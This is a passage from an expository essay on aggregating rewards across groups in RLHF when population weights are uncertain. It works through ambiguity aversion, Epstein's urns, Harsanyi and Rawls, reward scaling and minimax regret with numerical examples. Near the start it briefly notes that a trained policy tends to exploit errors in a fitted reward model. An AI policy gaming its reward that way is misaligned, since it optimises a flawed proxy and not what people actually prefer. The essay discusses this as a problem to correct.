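*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., June 2026) derives the same exponential formula for uncertainty about the reward model rather than the population weights. To keep a policy from exploiting errors in the fitted reward, the paper treats the reward r of each response as random, with a distribution that might come from an ensemble of separately trained reward models. An adversary can change that distribution subject to a Kullback-Leibler penalty, which gives each response an effective reward of −(1/a) · log E[exp(−a·r)].

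Three rules that developers already use with ensembles are special cases:

| Rule | Effective reward | Relation to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average over the ensemble | Limit as a goes to zero |
| Worst case | Lowest reward in the ensemble | Limit as a grows without bound |
| Variance-penalised | Mean − λ · variance | Exact for a normal distribution, with λ = a/2 |

Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance-penalised version for small ensembles, because a few models give too little information about the rest of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues also warn that this version can fall below the lowest reward in the ensemble, as it did for X above.

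They suggest setting a to 1/τ, where τ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model, so that the developer has one fewer number to choose. They accept that the two numbers serve different purposes. This would be a poor default for weights. With τ = 0.05, a would be 20, and the variance-penalised version would choose Z in the running example, although Y is better at every share.

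The formula's caution comes from assuming an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation without one, which leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, (1/a) · log E[exp(a·r)], so that uncertainty raises a response's effective reward. The case for assuming an adversary is that training favors responses that the reward model overrates, but uncertainty about the weights does not systematically bias rewards in one direction.

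Hahami and colleagues also correct each response separately, although the same population weights apply to all of a policy's responses. A policy that gives X and its mirror image V equally often has a certainty equivalent of 5, because its aggregate reward is 5 at every w. Correcting each response separately with a = 1 gives 5.88 for X and 2.68 for V, an average of only 4.28, because the adversary can assume that B is large when judging X and small when judging V. When the weights are uncertain, the developer should therefore apply φ to the policy's aggregate reward across all prompts, not to each response.

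### Who supplies the distribution and φ?

A developer must specify more to use the smooth model than to use the alternatives. Averaging needs only the mean weights. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, objects that the smooth model needs a set of probability distributions, a distribution over that set and a function φ, while the worst-case rule needs only the set.

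For sampling error, the distribution can come from the data. Bariletto and colleagues use a Bayesian posterior, which is a starting distribution updated on the data. In the earlier survey, where 30 of 100 random draws were members of B, a uniform starting distribution gives a posterior with a mean of 0.304 and a standard deviation of 0.045. The smooth rule then gives X unless a is above about 2.7, whereas the worst-case rule with a chi-squared set gave Y.

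A distribution is harder to get when the dispute is about which population to serve. Nobody could ever settle a bet on which population was the right one, so the second condition, about bets on which distribution is right, has little to do with any choice the developer could face. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, provide a newer foundation for the model that starts from preferences over ordinary acts alone, but they study the special case in which the decision maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. Data could reveal B's share of a country's adults, but not whom to count.

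The right value of a also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, a must be halved to keep the choices the same. In an example by Klibanoff and colleagues, an investor divides a dollar between a safe asset and an ambiguous one. As the coefficient of ambiguity aversion rises from 0 to 20 to 200, the share in the safe asset rises from 13% to 34% to 68%. A coefficient of 20 would be close to the worst case in the running example, but it has a weaker effect here because this investor's utilities differ by at most 0.12.

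One way to find a is to ask what sure reward would be as good as a simple gamble. Suppose the aggregate reward will be 5 or 7, depending on which of two equally credible estimates of w is right. A developer who considers a sure 5.9 just as good as this gamble has an a of about 0.2 and would choose X over Y. One whose answer is 5.8 has an a of about 0.4 and would choose Y. Many people would find it hard to say which of the two answers is theirs.

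It is also unclear whose attitude to ambiguity should count. Klibanoff and colleagues treat φ as a matter of taste, which suits an investor who bears the consequences. A developer chooses for other people, who may disagree about how cautious to be and are affected differently by caution. Moving from X to Y raises B's reward by 4 and lowers A's by 2, so members of B have a reason to argue for a high a even if they don't mind ambiguity.

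### Epstein's urns

Epstein's main objection is to the separation of φ from μ. His thought experiment uses two urns. (He begins with three balls in the first urn, but six make the variations easier to follow.) Two of the six balls carry the label r. The other four carry b or g, in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, and its label determines what goes into the second urn:

- r: one red ball, one blue and one green
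- b: one red ball and two blue
- g: one red ball and two green

Somebody then draws a ball from the second urn. People can bet on the first ball's label or the second ball's colour.

Both bets resemble Ellsberg's, so someone who dislikes ambiguity should avoid betting on b as well as on blue. But the label determines the odds of each colour, so a bet on the label is a bet on which distribution is right. The model's second condition requires people to evaluate such bets by expected utility, which rules out ambiguity aversion for bets on the label. Epstein finds this backwards, because people know less about the labels than about the colours.

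Epstein then supposes that the person learns that at least one ball carries b and at least one carries g. A bet on blue should now look better, because there is less ambiguity. But the person still considers b and g equally likely, and r as likely as before, so μ hasn't changed. Only a change in φ could explain the new attitude. Epstein concludes that φ doesn't describe a stable trait, and that economists have no justification for measuring it in urn experiments and then using it to explain financial markets.

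Finally, Epstein supposes that the person learns that μ gives the true odds of each label. No ambiguity remains, but with the same μ and φ the model still predicts an aversion to betting on blue. The person would then treat a two-stage lottery differently from a one-stage lottery with the same odds, which Epstein regards as a mistake.

Klibanoff and colleagues answered in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012) that Epstein had described the uncertainty too coarsely. What the person doesn't know is how many of the four balls carry b, so μ should be a distribution over the five possible numbers:

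| Balls with label b | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of drawing label b | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Chance of drawing blue | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

Both chances now vary, so a concave φ makes the person averse to both bets. The chance of b varies more, so the person is more averse to betting on b, as Epstein thought they should be. Learning that each label appears at least once removes the first and last columns, which makes a bet on blue more attractive with the same φ. Learning the exact number leaves one column, so the person maximises expected utility.

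This answers the example convincingly, but whoever applies the model then has more to decide. Epstein had anticipated this answer and objected that if the first urn exists only in the person's mind, an observer can always redescribe the uncertainty to fit the person's choices. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that the description should include all the information the person has, a principle that doesn't depend on what the person chooses. They add that a condition can be testable in some settings but not in others.

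The mistake that Epstein described can also occur with population weights. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two countries a company launches its system in, and B's share is 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other. If the developer has to choose the response before the toss, they should average the two shares first, because the odds are known. The average is 0.3, which makes X better. Applying φ to the two shares with a = 1 would wrongly give Y. The function φ should apply only to the uncertainty that remains after averaging over all known odds.

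Epstein's second thought experiment is about hedging. Two urns, filled independently by different people, each contain 50 balls, red or blue in unknown proportions. A person can bet on drawing red from one particular urn or let a coin flip decide which urn the bet is on. Epstein thinks an ambiguity-averse person could be indifferent, since neither urn offsets the other. Under the worst-case rule the coin has no value, because both urns might have the least favourable mixture. Klibanoff and colleagues think the coin helps in the same way as spreading money over unrelated investments, since it is less likely that both urns are unfavourable than that one is. They cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found evidence that ambiguity-averse people prefer to hedge in this way.

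This disagreement matters for a system that answers many kinds of questions. Suppose there are ten equally common topics, each with its own version of the running example and independent uncertainty about the weights. The worst-case rule uses the least favourable share for all ten topics at once, so it still gives Y everywhere. Under the exponential rule, a policy that treats every topic alike has the same certainty equivalent as in the single example with coefficient a/10. The choice between X everywhere and Y everywhere therefore changes at a ≈ 2.5 instead of 0.25, and a developer with a = 1 gives X. If the same doubt about which population to serve affects all ten topics, the threshold stays at 0.25.

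## Uncertainty about weights and concern for the worst-off

A developer might give Y instead of X for two different reasons. One is that B's share of the population could be larger than the best estimate, in which case X would be worse overall. The other is that B's members rate X at 1, and it may seem wrong to serve anyone that badly, however few they are. The two reasons are easy to confuse because both favour B in the running example.

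### When the share is known

Suppose a reliable count shows that B's share is exactly 0.1, and nobody disputes the target population. The plausible set then contains only that value, so the worst-case rule and smooth ambiguity aversion of any degree both choose the option with the highest aggregate reward at that value. This is X, with 8.2 against 6.8 for Y and 5.5 for Z.

Someone concerned for the worst-off learns from the count only that fewer people are badly served. Giving the worst-off group absolute priority leads to Z, whose lowest reward is 5.5, and a milder priority can lead to Y. But a developer who chose Y purely out of caution about the weights would switch to X after the count, and the reward of B's members would fall from 5 to 1.

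Caution about the weights can even work against the worst-off. Suppose a third group, C, makes up exactly 0.1 of the population. B's share could be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability, and A makes up the rest. The developer has to choose between two new responses, S and T:

| Response | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Aggregate, B = 0.1 | Aggregate, B = 0.3 | Aggregate, B = 0.5 |
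|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 7 | 7 | 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| T | 8 | 5 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

The worst-case rule picks S because its lowest aggregate reward is 6.4, while T's is 6.2. Averaging and a rule that puts the worst-off group first both pick T. Choosing S avoids uncertainty about how many people belong to A and how many to B, but it gives C a reward of 1.

### Where the concave function goes

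Smooth ambiguity aversion adds up the groups' rewards and then applies a concave function to the total at each possible set of weights:

Σ_w μ(w) · φ(Σ_g w_g · r_g(π)).

Priority for the worse-off applies a concave function, ψ, to each group's reward before adding them up:

Σ_g w̄_g · ψ(r_g(π)),

where w̄_g is the mean weight of group g. Because ψ flattens as rewards rise, an extra point counts for more in a group with a low reward. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. The sum is linear in the weights, so uncertainty about them drops out and only their mean matters, as with averaging.

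The table shows where the choice changes if both functions are exponential with coefficient a.

| Concave function applied across | B's share | X gives way to Y | Y gives way to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, equally likely | a ≈ 0.25 | Never |
| Groups | 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, equally likely | a ≈ 0.03 | a ≈ 2.4 |
| Weights | Exactly 0.1 | Never | Never |
| Groups | Exactly 0.1 | a ≈ 0.29 | a ≈ 4.6 |

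With uncertain shares, the change from X to Y happens at a much lower a across groups than across weights, because rewards vary far more between groups than the aggregate varies between weights. With two groups, the variance of the aggregate across weights is (r_A − r_B)² · Var(w), and the variance of the rewards across groups is (r_A − r_B)² · w̄(1 − w̄), where w̄ is B's mean share. Here Var(w) is 0.027 and w̄(1 − w̄) is 0.21, so the variance across groups is about eight times as large.

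The two formulas give the same result in one extreme case, where the whole population belongs either to A, with probability 0.7, or to B, with probability 0.3. The aggregate reward is then always the reward of a single group, so applying φ to the aggregate is the same as applying it to the groups' rewards. This case is artificial for a population, but it exactly describes one person who doesn't know which group they will belong to.

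The worst-case rule can also be used for either reason. Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes a game in which one player designs a society and an adversary then decides which member the designer becomes. The designer's best strategy is to make the worst-off member as well off as possible. If the adversary may only choose weights from a restricted set, the designer maximises the lowest weighted sum over that set, which is the worst-case rule over weights. Some of the resulting objectives weight people by rank, from worst-off to best-off. Cousins notes that these also follow from fairness axioms that do not involve robustness.

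A developer who caps each group's weight at twice its reference value, and so maximises the average reward of the worst-off half, might therefore be guarding against bad recruitment or might care especially about that half. Once better data arrive, the developer should narrow the set of allowed weights if it was based on evidence, but keep it unchanged if it expresses a moral priority.

Cousins also uses a family of averages called power means, (Σ_g w_g · r_g^p)^(1/p), which put more emphasis on low rewards as p falls. With B's share at exactly 0.1, X still wins at p = 0 (the geometric mean), scoring 7.2 to Y's 6.8. At p = −1, Y wins with 6.7, while Z scores 5.5 and X scores 5.0. But power means need nonnegative rewards with a meaningful zero, which comparisons can't supply.

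### Harsanyi's observer and Rawls's veil

Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both tried to derive a rule for society from the choice of someone who doesn't know which member they will be. Rawls called this condition a veil of ignorance. It is meant to make the choice impartial, since someone who might be anybody has no reason to favour themselves.

Harsanyi's impartial observer can compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another. If the observer were certain to be a particular person, they would rank outcomes as that person does. Harsanyi gave the observer an equal chance of being anybody and assumed that they maximise expected utility, so they rank outcomes by average utility. Rawls denied that people behind the veil have any basis for assigning probabilities and concluded that they would make the lowest position as good as possible. According to *What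 is the general Welfare?* (2025), Harsanyi's rule treats equals equally in advance, while Rawls's guards against extreme deprivation but ignores how welfare is distributed above the minimum.

If B's share is exactly 0.1, Harsanyi's observer has a 10% chance of being in B and chooses X, while Rawls's rule selects Z. The choices differ even though the make-up of the population is known.

### The ignorant observer

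*The ignorant observer* (Gajdos and Kandil, 2008) presents a model that allows for both conclusions. Its observer ranks allocations, which specify what each person gets, together with a set of probability distributions over who the observer might be. The set describes the available information, unlike the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, which reflects the decision maker's own caution. Under complete ignorance, the set contains every distribution, including those in which the observer is certain to be one particular person.

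Besides technical conditions such as continuity, the main axioms are:

1. If one allocation is better than another under every distribution in the set, it is better overall.
2. An observer who is certain to be a particular person ranks outcomes as that person does.
3. From the observer's point of view, everybody's well-being has the same possible range. (This puts all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.)
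4. Some allocations make it equally good to be anybody. Mixing two allocations with one of these, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
5. If two allocations are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. People's names don't matter.
7. If two equally good allocations have the same worst distribution, a mixture of them is exactly as good as either.

Without the last two axioms, the observer takes the lowest expected utility over some subset of the possible distributions. The last two fix the shape of that subset. It is the full set shrunk towards equal chances, and a number θ between 0 and 1 sets how much of its original size remains. The value of an outcome y for n people is then

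V(y) = θ · min over i of V_i(y) + (1 − θ) · (1/n) · Σ_i V_i(y),

where V_i is person i's utility. This mixture of Rawls's minimum and Harsanyi's average has the same form as the contamination formula. There, θ was the part of the population whose make-up nobody knew. Here it measures how much the observer dislikes not knowing who they will be, so a better census would not reduce it. If B's share is exactly 0.1 and the running example's rewards keep their common scale, the choice moves from X to Y at θ ≈ 0.26 and from Y to Z at θ ≈ 0.72.

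Each extreme requires a strong further assumption. Setting θ = 1 requires the observer to find complete ignorance no better than any known odds, including certainty of being the worst-off person. Gajdos and Kandil consider this attitude to uncertainty very unlikely. Setting θ = 0 requires the observer to be neutral towards uncertainty, so that mixing equally good allocations never helps. Gajdos and Kandil argue that Harsanyi and Rawls each assumed an attitude to uncertainty that impartiality doesn't require, and that impartiality therefore can't settle their dispute.

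### Diamond's objection

Gajdos and Kandil's case against neutrality comes from an objection that the economist Peter Diamond raised against Harsanyi in 1967. In the table, f and g are two allocations and h is an equal mixture of them, such as a fair coin toss between the two.

| Allocation | Two people | Value | Three people | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1, 0 | (1 − θ)/2 | 1, 0, 0 | (1 − θ)/3 |
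| g | 0, 1 | (1 − θ)/2 | 0, 1, 0 | (1 − θ)/3 |
| h | ½, ½ | ½ | ½, ½, 0 | (1 − θ)/3 |

With two people, Harsanyi's rule ranks all three allocations equally, although h gives both people a chance and each of the others favours one person. If θ is above 0, h is better.

With three people, the formula does not rate h any higher for treating the first two more equally, because the third still gets 0. This follows from axiom 7, and Gajdos and Kandil accept that Diamond's objection applies again here. They defend the axiom with another case, in which f gives 1, 0, 0 and g gives 1, 1, 0. They argue that an observer who finds these equally good must care a great deal about the third person and so has no reason to expect a mixture to help. But under their formula, an observer can find f and g equally good only if θ = 1, so the defence applies only to observers who agree with Rawls.

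They credit Grant, Kajii, Polak and Safra with a deeper answer to Diamond. In that answer, the observer distinguishes the chance of getting an outcome from the chance of being a particular person. An observer who prefers to randomise over outcomes rather than identities then applies a concave function to each person's expected utility, as in the formula for priority above. *Impartial Observer Theorem with Ambiguity*, by Gomes de Oliveira, extends that model to unknown odds over both identities and outcomes, and again finds cases between Harsanyi and Rawls.

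Diamond's case resembles a policy that gives X and its mirror image, V, equally often. If A and B are equally large, X, V and the mixture all have an aggregate reward of 5, but only the mixture gives each group 5 on average. The single coin toss in Diamond's case would still leave one person with nothing, so some people may doubt that the toss makes the outcome fairer. But a language model answers many prompts, so members of both groups would get their preferred response about half the time.

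### Does ambiguity aversion lead to egalitarianism?

Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives people behind the veil some beliefs about their chances, but not full confidence in them. The argument has five premises:

1. What people prefer behind the veil shows which distributions of welfare are better.
2. They can compare different people's welfare.
3. They may think that several sets of chances are possible.
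4. When choosing for others whose attitudes to risk are unknown, they should take the more cautious option, within reason. (This comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak.)
5. Aversion to ambiguity is a reasonable form of aversion to risk.

To support the last premise, Stefánsson compares a fair coin with one that has either two heads or two tails. A bet on heads has a 50% chance of winning with the fair coin, and either a 0% or a 100% chance with the other. If the second coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the average chance of winning is also 50%, but the possible chances are more spread out. Someone who prefers the fair coin is averse to spread in the chances, just as a risk-averse person is averse to spread in the winnings.

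To represent this preference, Stefánsson lets the value of an outcome depend on how likely it was. Losing after a fair chance, for example, may be better than losing a bet that nobody could have won. Behind the veil, the chance of ending up in a group is that group's share of the population. The value of a distribution D is therefore

Σ_i α_i · u(X_i, D),

where α_i is group i's share and u(X_i, D) is the value of belonging to that group when the whole distribution is D. Stefánsson proves that if u didn't depend on D, people behind the veil would have to be neutral towards ambiguity. This rules out average utility. A similar proof rules out prioritarianism, in which a person's contribution depends on their own welfare and not on how others fare. What remains is a view on which the distribution itself matters, and Stefánsson reads it as a form of egalitarianism.

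The proofs rule out the two rival views, but ambiguity aversion does not by itself favour equality. Suppose a society in which everybody is well off has a value of 9 and one in which everybody is badly off has a value of 4. People who are averse to ambiguity prefer a known 50% chance of being well off to an even bet on which of these societies they will join. A society that is half well off and half badly off must therefore have a value above 6.5, the average of the two. Many egalitarians would put it below 6.5, since the two uniform societies contain no inequality. Stefánsson reaches the egalitarian result by also assuming a general aversion to risk, which has to outweigh the effect of ambiguity aversion.

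Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, found a similar conflict. They consider a planner with enough resources to protect two of three buildings from an earthquake. If the planner fully protects two, exactly one building collapses. If they spread the resources evenly, each building has a one-in-three chance of collapsing, and anywhere from none to all three could collapse, depending on how the risks are connected. Nobody knows how they are connected, so the fairer plan makes the total more ambiguous.

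They prove that this holds in general when each person either survives or dies and the planner counts deaths. One allocation is more equal than another exactly when every probability distribution of total deaths possible under the less equal allocation is also possible under the more equal one. In an example with three people, the cost is the square of the number of deaths. As the chances of death move from 10%, 50% and 90% to 50% each, the highest possible expected cost rises from 2.9 to 4.5, while the lowest stays at 2.5.

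Under the α-maxmin rule, a planner can always favour equality and always avoid aggregate ambiguity only if they are indifferent between more and less equal allocations. The results change if the planner doesn't simply count deaths. If even one death counts as a total loss, as Blanchet and colleagues suggest it might for an infectious virus, a planner who considers only the worst case meets both criteria. But this planner is also indifferent, because equalising the risks doesn't change the worst case.

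The theorem doesn't carry over to population weights, because it concerns uncertainty about whether losses occur together. When the weights are uncertain, giving every group the same reward removes the ambiguity, as with Z. With two groups, narrowing the gap in rewards always reduces both inequality and ambiguity, but with three groups, less inequality doesn't always mean less ambiguity, as with S and T.

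### Does the veil justify caution about the weights?

The observer behind the veil doesn't know which person they will be, whereas the developer doesn't know how many people belong to B. A survey should reduce the developer's uncertainty but not the observer's, because not knowing who they will be makes the observer impartial.

An observer could have both kinds of uncertainty. Their chance of being in B would then be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, much like the chance of winning a bet on Ellsberg's urn. An observer who followed Harsanyi would use the mean, 0.3, and choose X. One who used an exponential φ with a above 0.25 would choose Y. The veil is therefore compatible with caution about the weights, but the caution comes from the observer's φ.

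Buchak's principle of choosing cautiously for others gives a reason for aversion to uncertain weights, but it covers more than the weights. If the observer should be cautious about the odds of being in B, they should presumably also be cautious about being in B, where X has a reward of only 1, even if B's share were known to be exactly 0.1. The principle therefore supports concern for the worst-off at least as strongly as it supports aversion to uncertain weights.

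It is also hard to find anyone who is burdened by uncertainty about the weights. Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve treat uncertainty as a burden because it makes people's prospects worse, a view that *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian, 2019) summarises and criticises. In their example, a patient, Ann, will go blind without treatment. One treatment works half the time, and another has unknown odds. They hold that a doctor should prefer the known odds for Ann's sake. Uncertain weights don't affect people in this way, because a member of B gets a reward of 1 from X whether B's share is 0.1 or 0.5. Rowe and Voorhoeve also take into account uncertainty about how well-being will be distributed across the population, and only this part of their view applies to weights.

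Jabarian objects that avoiding ambiguity can lower the chance of success. Suppose Ann is cured if two balls drawn from an urn, with replacement, are the same colour. An urn with equal numbers of two colours gives her a 50% chance. If the share p of one colour is unknown, her chance is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50% and is 68% if p is 0.8. This is a problem for a rule that penalises every ambiguous draw, but not for the worst-case or smooth rules, which would evaluate the overall chance and so never rank the unknown urn lower. Jabarian's other objection, which applies more directly to a developer, is that a planner has no good reason to impose caution on Ann if she is willing to accept the unknown odds.

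Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, shows that a set of conditions together require an impartial observer to be neutral towards uncertainty rather than cautious. These conditions are weaker than those of the main theories of rational choice, including the worst-case and smooth models. The observer must not care who gets which level of well-being. A prospect whose outcome is at least as good as another's in every possible state must be at least as good overall. The observer must also respond to what is good for individuals, in a weak sense that leaves room for concern about equality. The framework fits the developer's problem if each state specifies who belongs to B.

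Bradley presents the result as a dilemma, so anyone who wants an ambiguity-averse observer has to say which condition to give up. In *Welfare economics, risk and uncertainty*, Fleurbaey (2018) asks whether social decisions should be averse to ambiguity at all. According to Stefánsson, Fleurbaey thinks such aversion may be permissible in personal choices but not in social evaluation.

A developer who wants to protect B because its members rate X at 1 should therefore apply the concave function to the groups' rewards, so that a better estimate of B's share can't remove the protection entirely. But this depends on B's 1 really being lower than A's 5.5, which comparisons within each group can't establish.

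## Comparing rewards across groups, and minimising regret

Comparisons can't show how one group's rewards stand against another's, because adding a constant to all of B's rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged. This is what the running example looks like with 5 points added to B's rewards:

| Response | Reward for A | Reward for B | Aggregate, w = 0.1 | Aggregate, w = 0.3 | Aggregate, w = 0.5 |
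|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 6 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Y | 7 | 10 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Z | 5.5 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The worst-case rule now picks X instead of Y, because X's lowest aggregate reward is 7.5 and Y's is 7.3. Averaging still ranks X first, Y second and Z third, with the same gaps between them.

Adding a constant c to B's rewards adds c · w to the aggregate reward of every policy. At any one share, all policies gain equally, so averaging still ranks them the same way. But the worst-case rule compares X at one share with Y at another, and these gain different amounts. Any c above 4.5 moves the choice to X. If c is very large, every response does worst when B's share is smallest, so the rule picks the best response for w = 0.1. If c is very negative, it picks the best response for w = 0.5.

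Smooth ambiguity aversion has the same problem, because c changes how much each response's aggregate reward varies with w. In the original example, Y varied less than X, so the exponential rule switched to Y at a ≈ 0.25. With 5 points added, X and Y vary equally, and the rule chooses X however large a is. With 5 points subtracted, the rule switches to Y at a ≈ 0.13.

A change of scale affects every rule, including averaging. Doubling B's rewards widens B's gap between X and Y from 4 to 8, while A's gap stays at 2. At w = 0.3, Y then beats X by 7.9 to 6.9. Doubling B's weight relative to A's, which would raise B's share from 30% to about 46%, would give the same ranking. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) stresses that doubling one person's rewards never changes which policy is best for that person, but can change which policy has the highest total.

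The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of rewards by assuming that everybody's choices are equally noisy, so a gap of 2 always means an 88% win rate. If B's raters read the answers more carefully than A's, they will choose more consistently, and the fitted gaps between their rewards will be larger even if they care no more about the outcome.

### Ways to fix levels and scales

One convention gives each group's worst option a value of 0 and its best option a value of 1. Gajdos and Kandil do this for their ignorant observer, replacing each reward r with (r − min) / (max − min). In the original example, A's values become 1 for X, 0.43 for Y and 0 for Z, and B's become 0, 0.89 and 1. Averaging and the worst-case rule then both pick X, which has a worst-case value of 0.50, compared with 0.47 for Y.

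Scaling utilities this way assumes that the best option is equally good for everyone and the worst equally bad, so a group that hardly cares which answer it gets counts as much per person as one that cares a great deal. Gajdos and Kandil don't claim that the scaled utilities measure people's actual well-being.

The result also depends on which options are included. Suppose the developer adds a gibberish response, which both groups rate at −10. Y now has a higher average rescaled reward than X, 0.917 to 0.913, although nobody would choose the gibberish. The worst responses a language model could write are far from anything a developer wants to use, and reward models have little data on them.

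Other ways of scaling utilities make other assumptions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each person's utility as a list of weights on features. It scales every list to Euclidean length 1 before averaging, and mentions making the weights sum to 1 as an alternative. The two methods differ for people who care about several features. Someone who cares equally about two has weights of 0.71 each under the first method and 0.5 each under the second, while someone who cares about only one has a weight of 1 under both.

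Alamdari and colleagues avoid choosing a scale by using only each person's ranking of policies, which can't change when that person's rewards are shifted or stretched. One of their rules scores a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less, then adds the scores across people. But the strength of a person's preference between two policies then matters only through the number of policies they rank between the two. The rule is also hard to compute, so they use integer programming, a general method for difficult optimisation problems.

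The reference model is a natural zero point, so the developer can measure each group's reward as a gain over what the group gets from that model. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists several bargaining rules that similarly measure gains from what each party would get if the talks failed. To compare gains between groups, the developer has to assume that the reference model serves all groups equally well. If A's preferences shaped that model, B starts from a worse position, and this method hides the difference.

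Measuring gains also makes the worst-case rule favour the response the reference model already gives. If the reference model always gives X, X has a gain of 0 at every share, while Y loses 1.4 points at w = 0.1, so the rule keeps X. If the reference model always gives Y, the rule keeps Y, because X loses 1.0 points at w = 0.5.

Subtracting a baseline does not fix the scale of each group's rewards. The Nash bargaining rule multiplies the parties' gains, so doubling one party's gains doubles every product and changes no ranking. But scale matters again when the population weights are uncertain. The weighted version of the rule maximises Σ_g w_g · log(gain of group g), and multiplying B's gains by k adds w · log k to this sum. Like the 5 points above, this is a constant multiplied by w, so it can change the worst-case choice.

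A third approach uses anchors, which are items whose values everybody agrees on. Health economists conventionally give death a value of 0 and perfect health a value of 1, and value other states in between (Manski, 2024, *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*). Some studies also allow states worse than death. A developer could use a plainly wrong train time and a correct one as anchors, because each is probably worth about the same to A as to B. One anchor fixes the level of a group's rewards, and two fix the scale as well.

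Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a result of this kind for reward models that also predict how much people's judgements of a response vary. They suppose that judgements of a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The chance that someone prefers the first of two responses is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

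where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to every r changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number. Comparisons alone therefore can't identify the level of the means or the common scale of the means and standard deviations.

Two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, are enough to identify both. For each response, the developer asks whether it is above each threshold, as when a rater calls it bad, normal or good. If a fraction q₁ of judgements exceed the lower threshold and q₂ exceed the upper one, let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

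s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 8, and 84% of judgements of a response exceed 4 while 16% exceed 8. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −1, so s is 2 and r is 6.

Fitting this model to each group separately would put A's and B's rewards on a common scale only if both groups mean the same thing by "good". If B's raters are stricter by one point, all their rewards come out one point too low. Fang and colleagues took their anchor labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Doing the same here would be cheap, but it would measure both groups by those models' standards instead of their own.

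### Minimax regret

If nobody can agree on anchors, the developer can choose a rule that doesn't need the levels. The regret of a policy at weights w is its shortfall from the best policy for those weights:

regret_w(π) = [max over π′ of R_w(π′)] − R_w(π).

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, means choosing the policy whose largest regret across the plausible set of weights is smallest. If the developer adds a constant c_g to each group's rewards, both terms of the regret rise by Σ_g w_g · c_g, so the constants cancel at every w. Rescaling a group's rewards, however, can change which policy is chosen. In the running example, doubling B's rewards moves the minimax-regret choice from X to Y.

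| Response | Regret, w = 0.1 | Regret, w = 0.3 | Regret, w = 0.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Y | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Z | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Minimax regret picks X, while the worst-case rule picked Y. The worst-case rule uses only the scores at w = 0.5, whereas minimax regret also includes the fact that Y scores 1.4 points below the best option if B's share is only 0.1.

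If the developer knows nothing about the weights, the largest regret always occurs when the whole population belongs to one group. If everyone is in A, the regrets are 0 for X, 2.0 for Y and 3.5 for Z. If everyone is in B, they are 4.5, 0.5 and 0. The largest regrets are 4.5, 2.0 and 3.5, so minimising the largest regret picks Y. The worst-case rule picks Z, which gives B 0.5 points more than Y does but gives A 1.5 points less.

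Randomising can lower the largest regret. If the policy gives X with probability p and Y otherwise, its regret is 1.4 · (1 − p) at w = 0.1 and 1.0 · p at w = 0.5. The larger of the two is lowest at p ≈ 0.58, where both are about 0.58, well below the 1.0 for always giving X. With no information about the weights, the best policy gives X a quarter of the time and Y the rest, for a largest regret of 1.5. Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that a planner who can't randomise can give each option only a probability of 0 or 1, while the best probabilities for limiting regret often lie in between. A language model already randomises, so this takes no extra work from the developer.

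Like the worst-case rule, minimax regret ignores how likely each share is. Without randomising, it always selects whichever of two responses is better at the midpoint of the interval of possible shares, because the gap between them changes at a constant rate as the share increases. Here the midpoint is 0.3, so it selects X. If the interval ran from 0.1 to 0.6, the midpoint would be 0.35 and it would select Y, even if a share of 0.6 were extremely unlikely.

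Manski's 2024 paper applies both rules to a vote between a status quo and a new policy. Everyone's utility is measured on a common scale from 0 to 1. The planner knows how well people do under the status quo and who would vote for the new policy, but not by how much anyone prefers either, so the new policy's average utility could be higher or lower than the status quo's. Under the worst-case rule, the planner always keeps the status quo, whatever the vote. Under minimax regret, the planner adopts the new policy if its vote share exceeds the average utility of the status quo. Suppose everybody has a utility of 0.4 under the status quo and 45% prefer the new policy. The largest possible regret is 0.27 for keeping the status quo and 0.22 for switching, so a planner using minimax regret switches, although a majority voted against the new policy. A developer who knows how satisfied people are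 with the current model, and how often they prefer the new one, faces much the same choice.

### Dependence on irrelevant options

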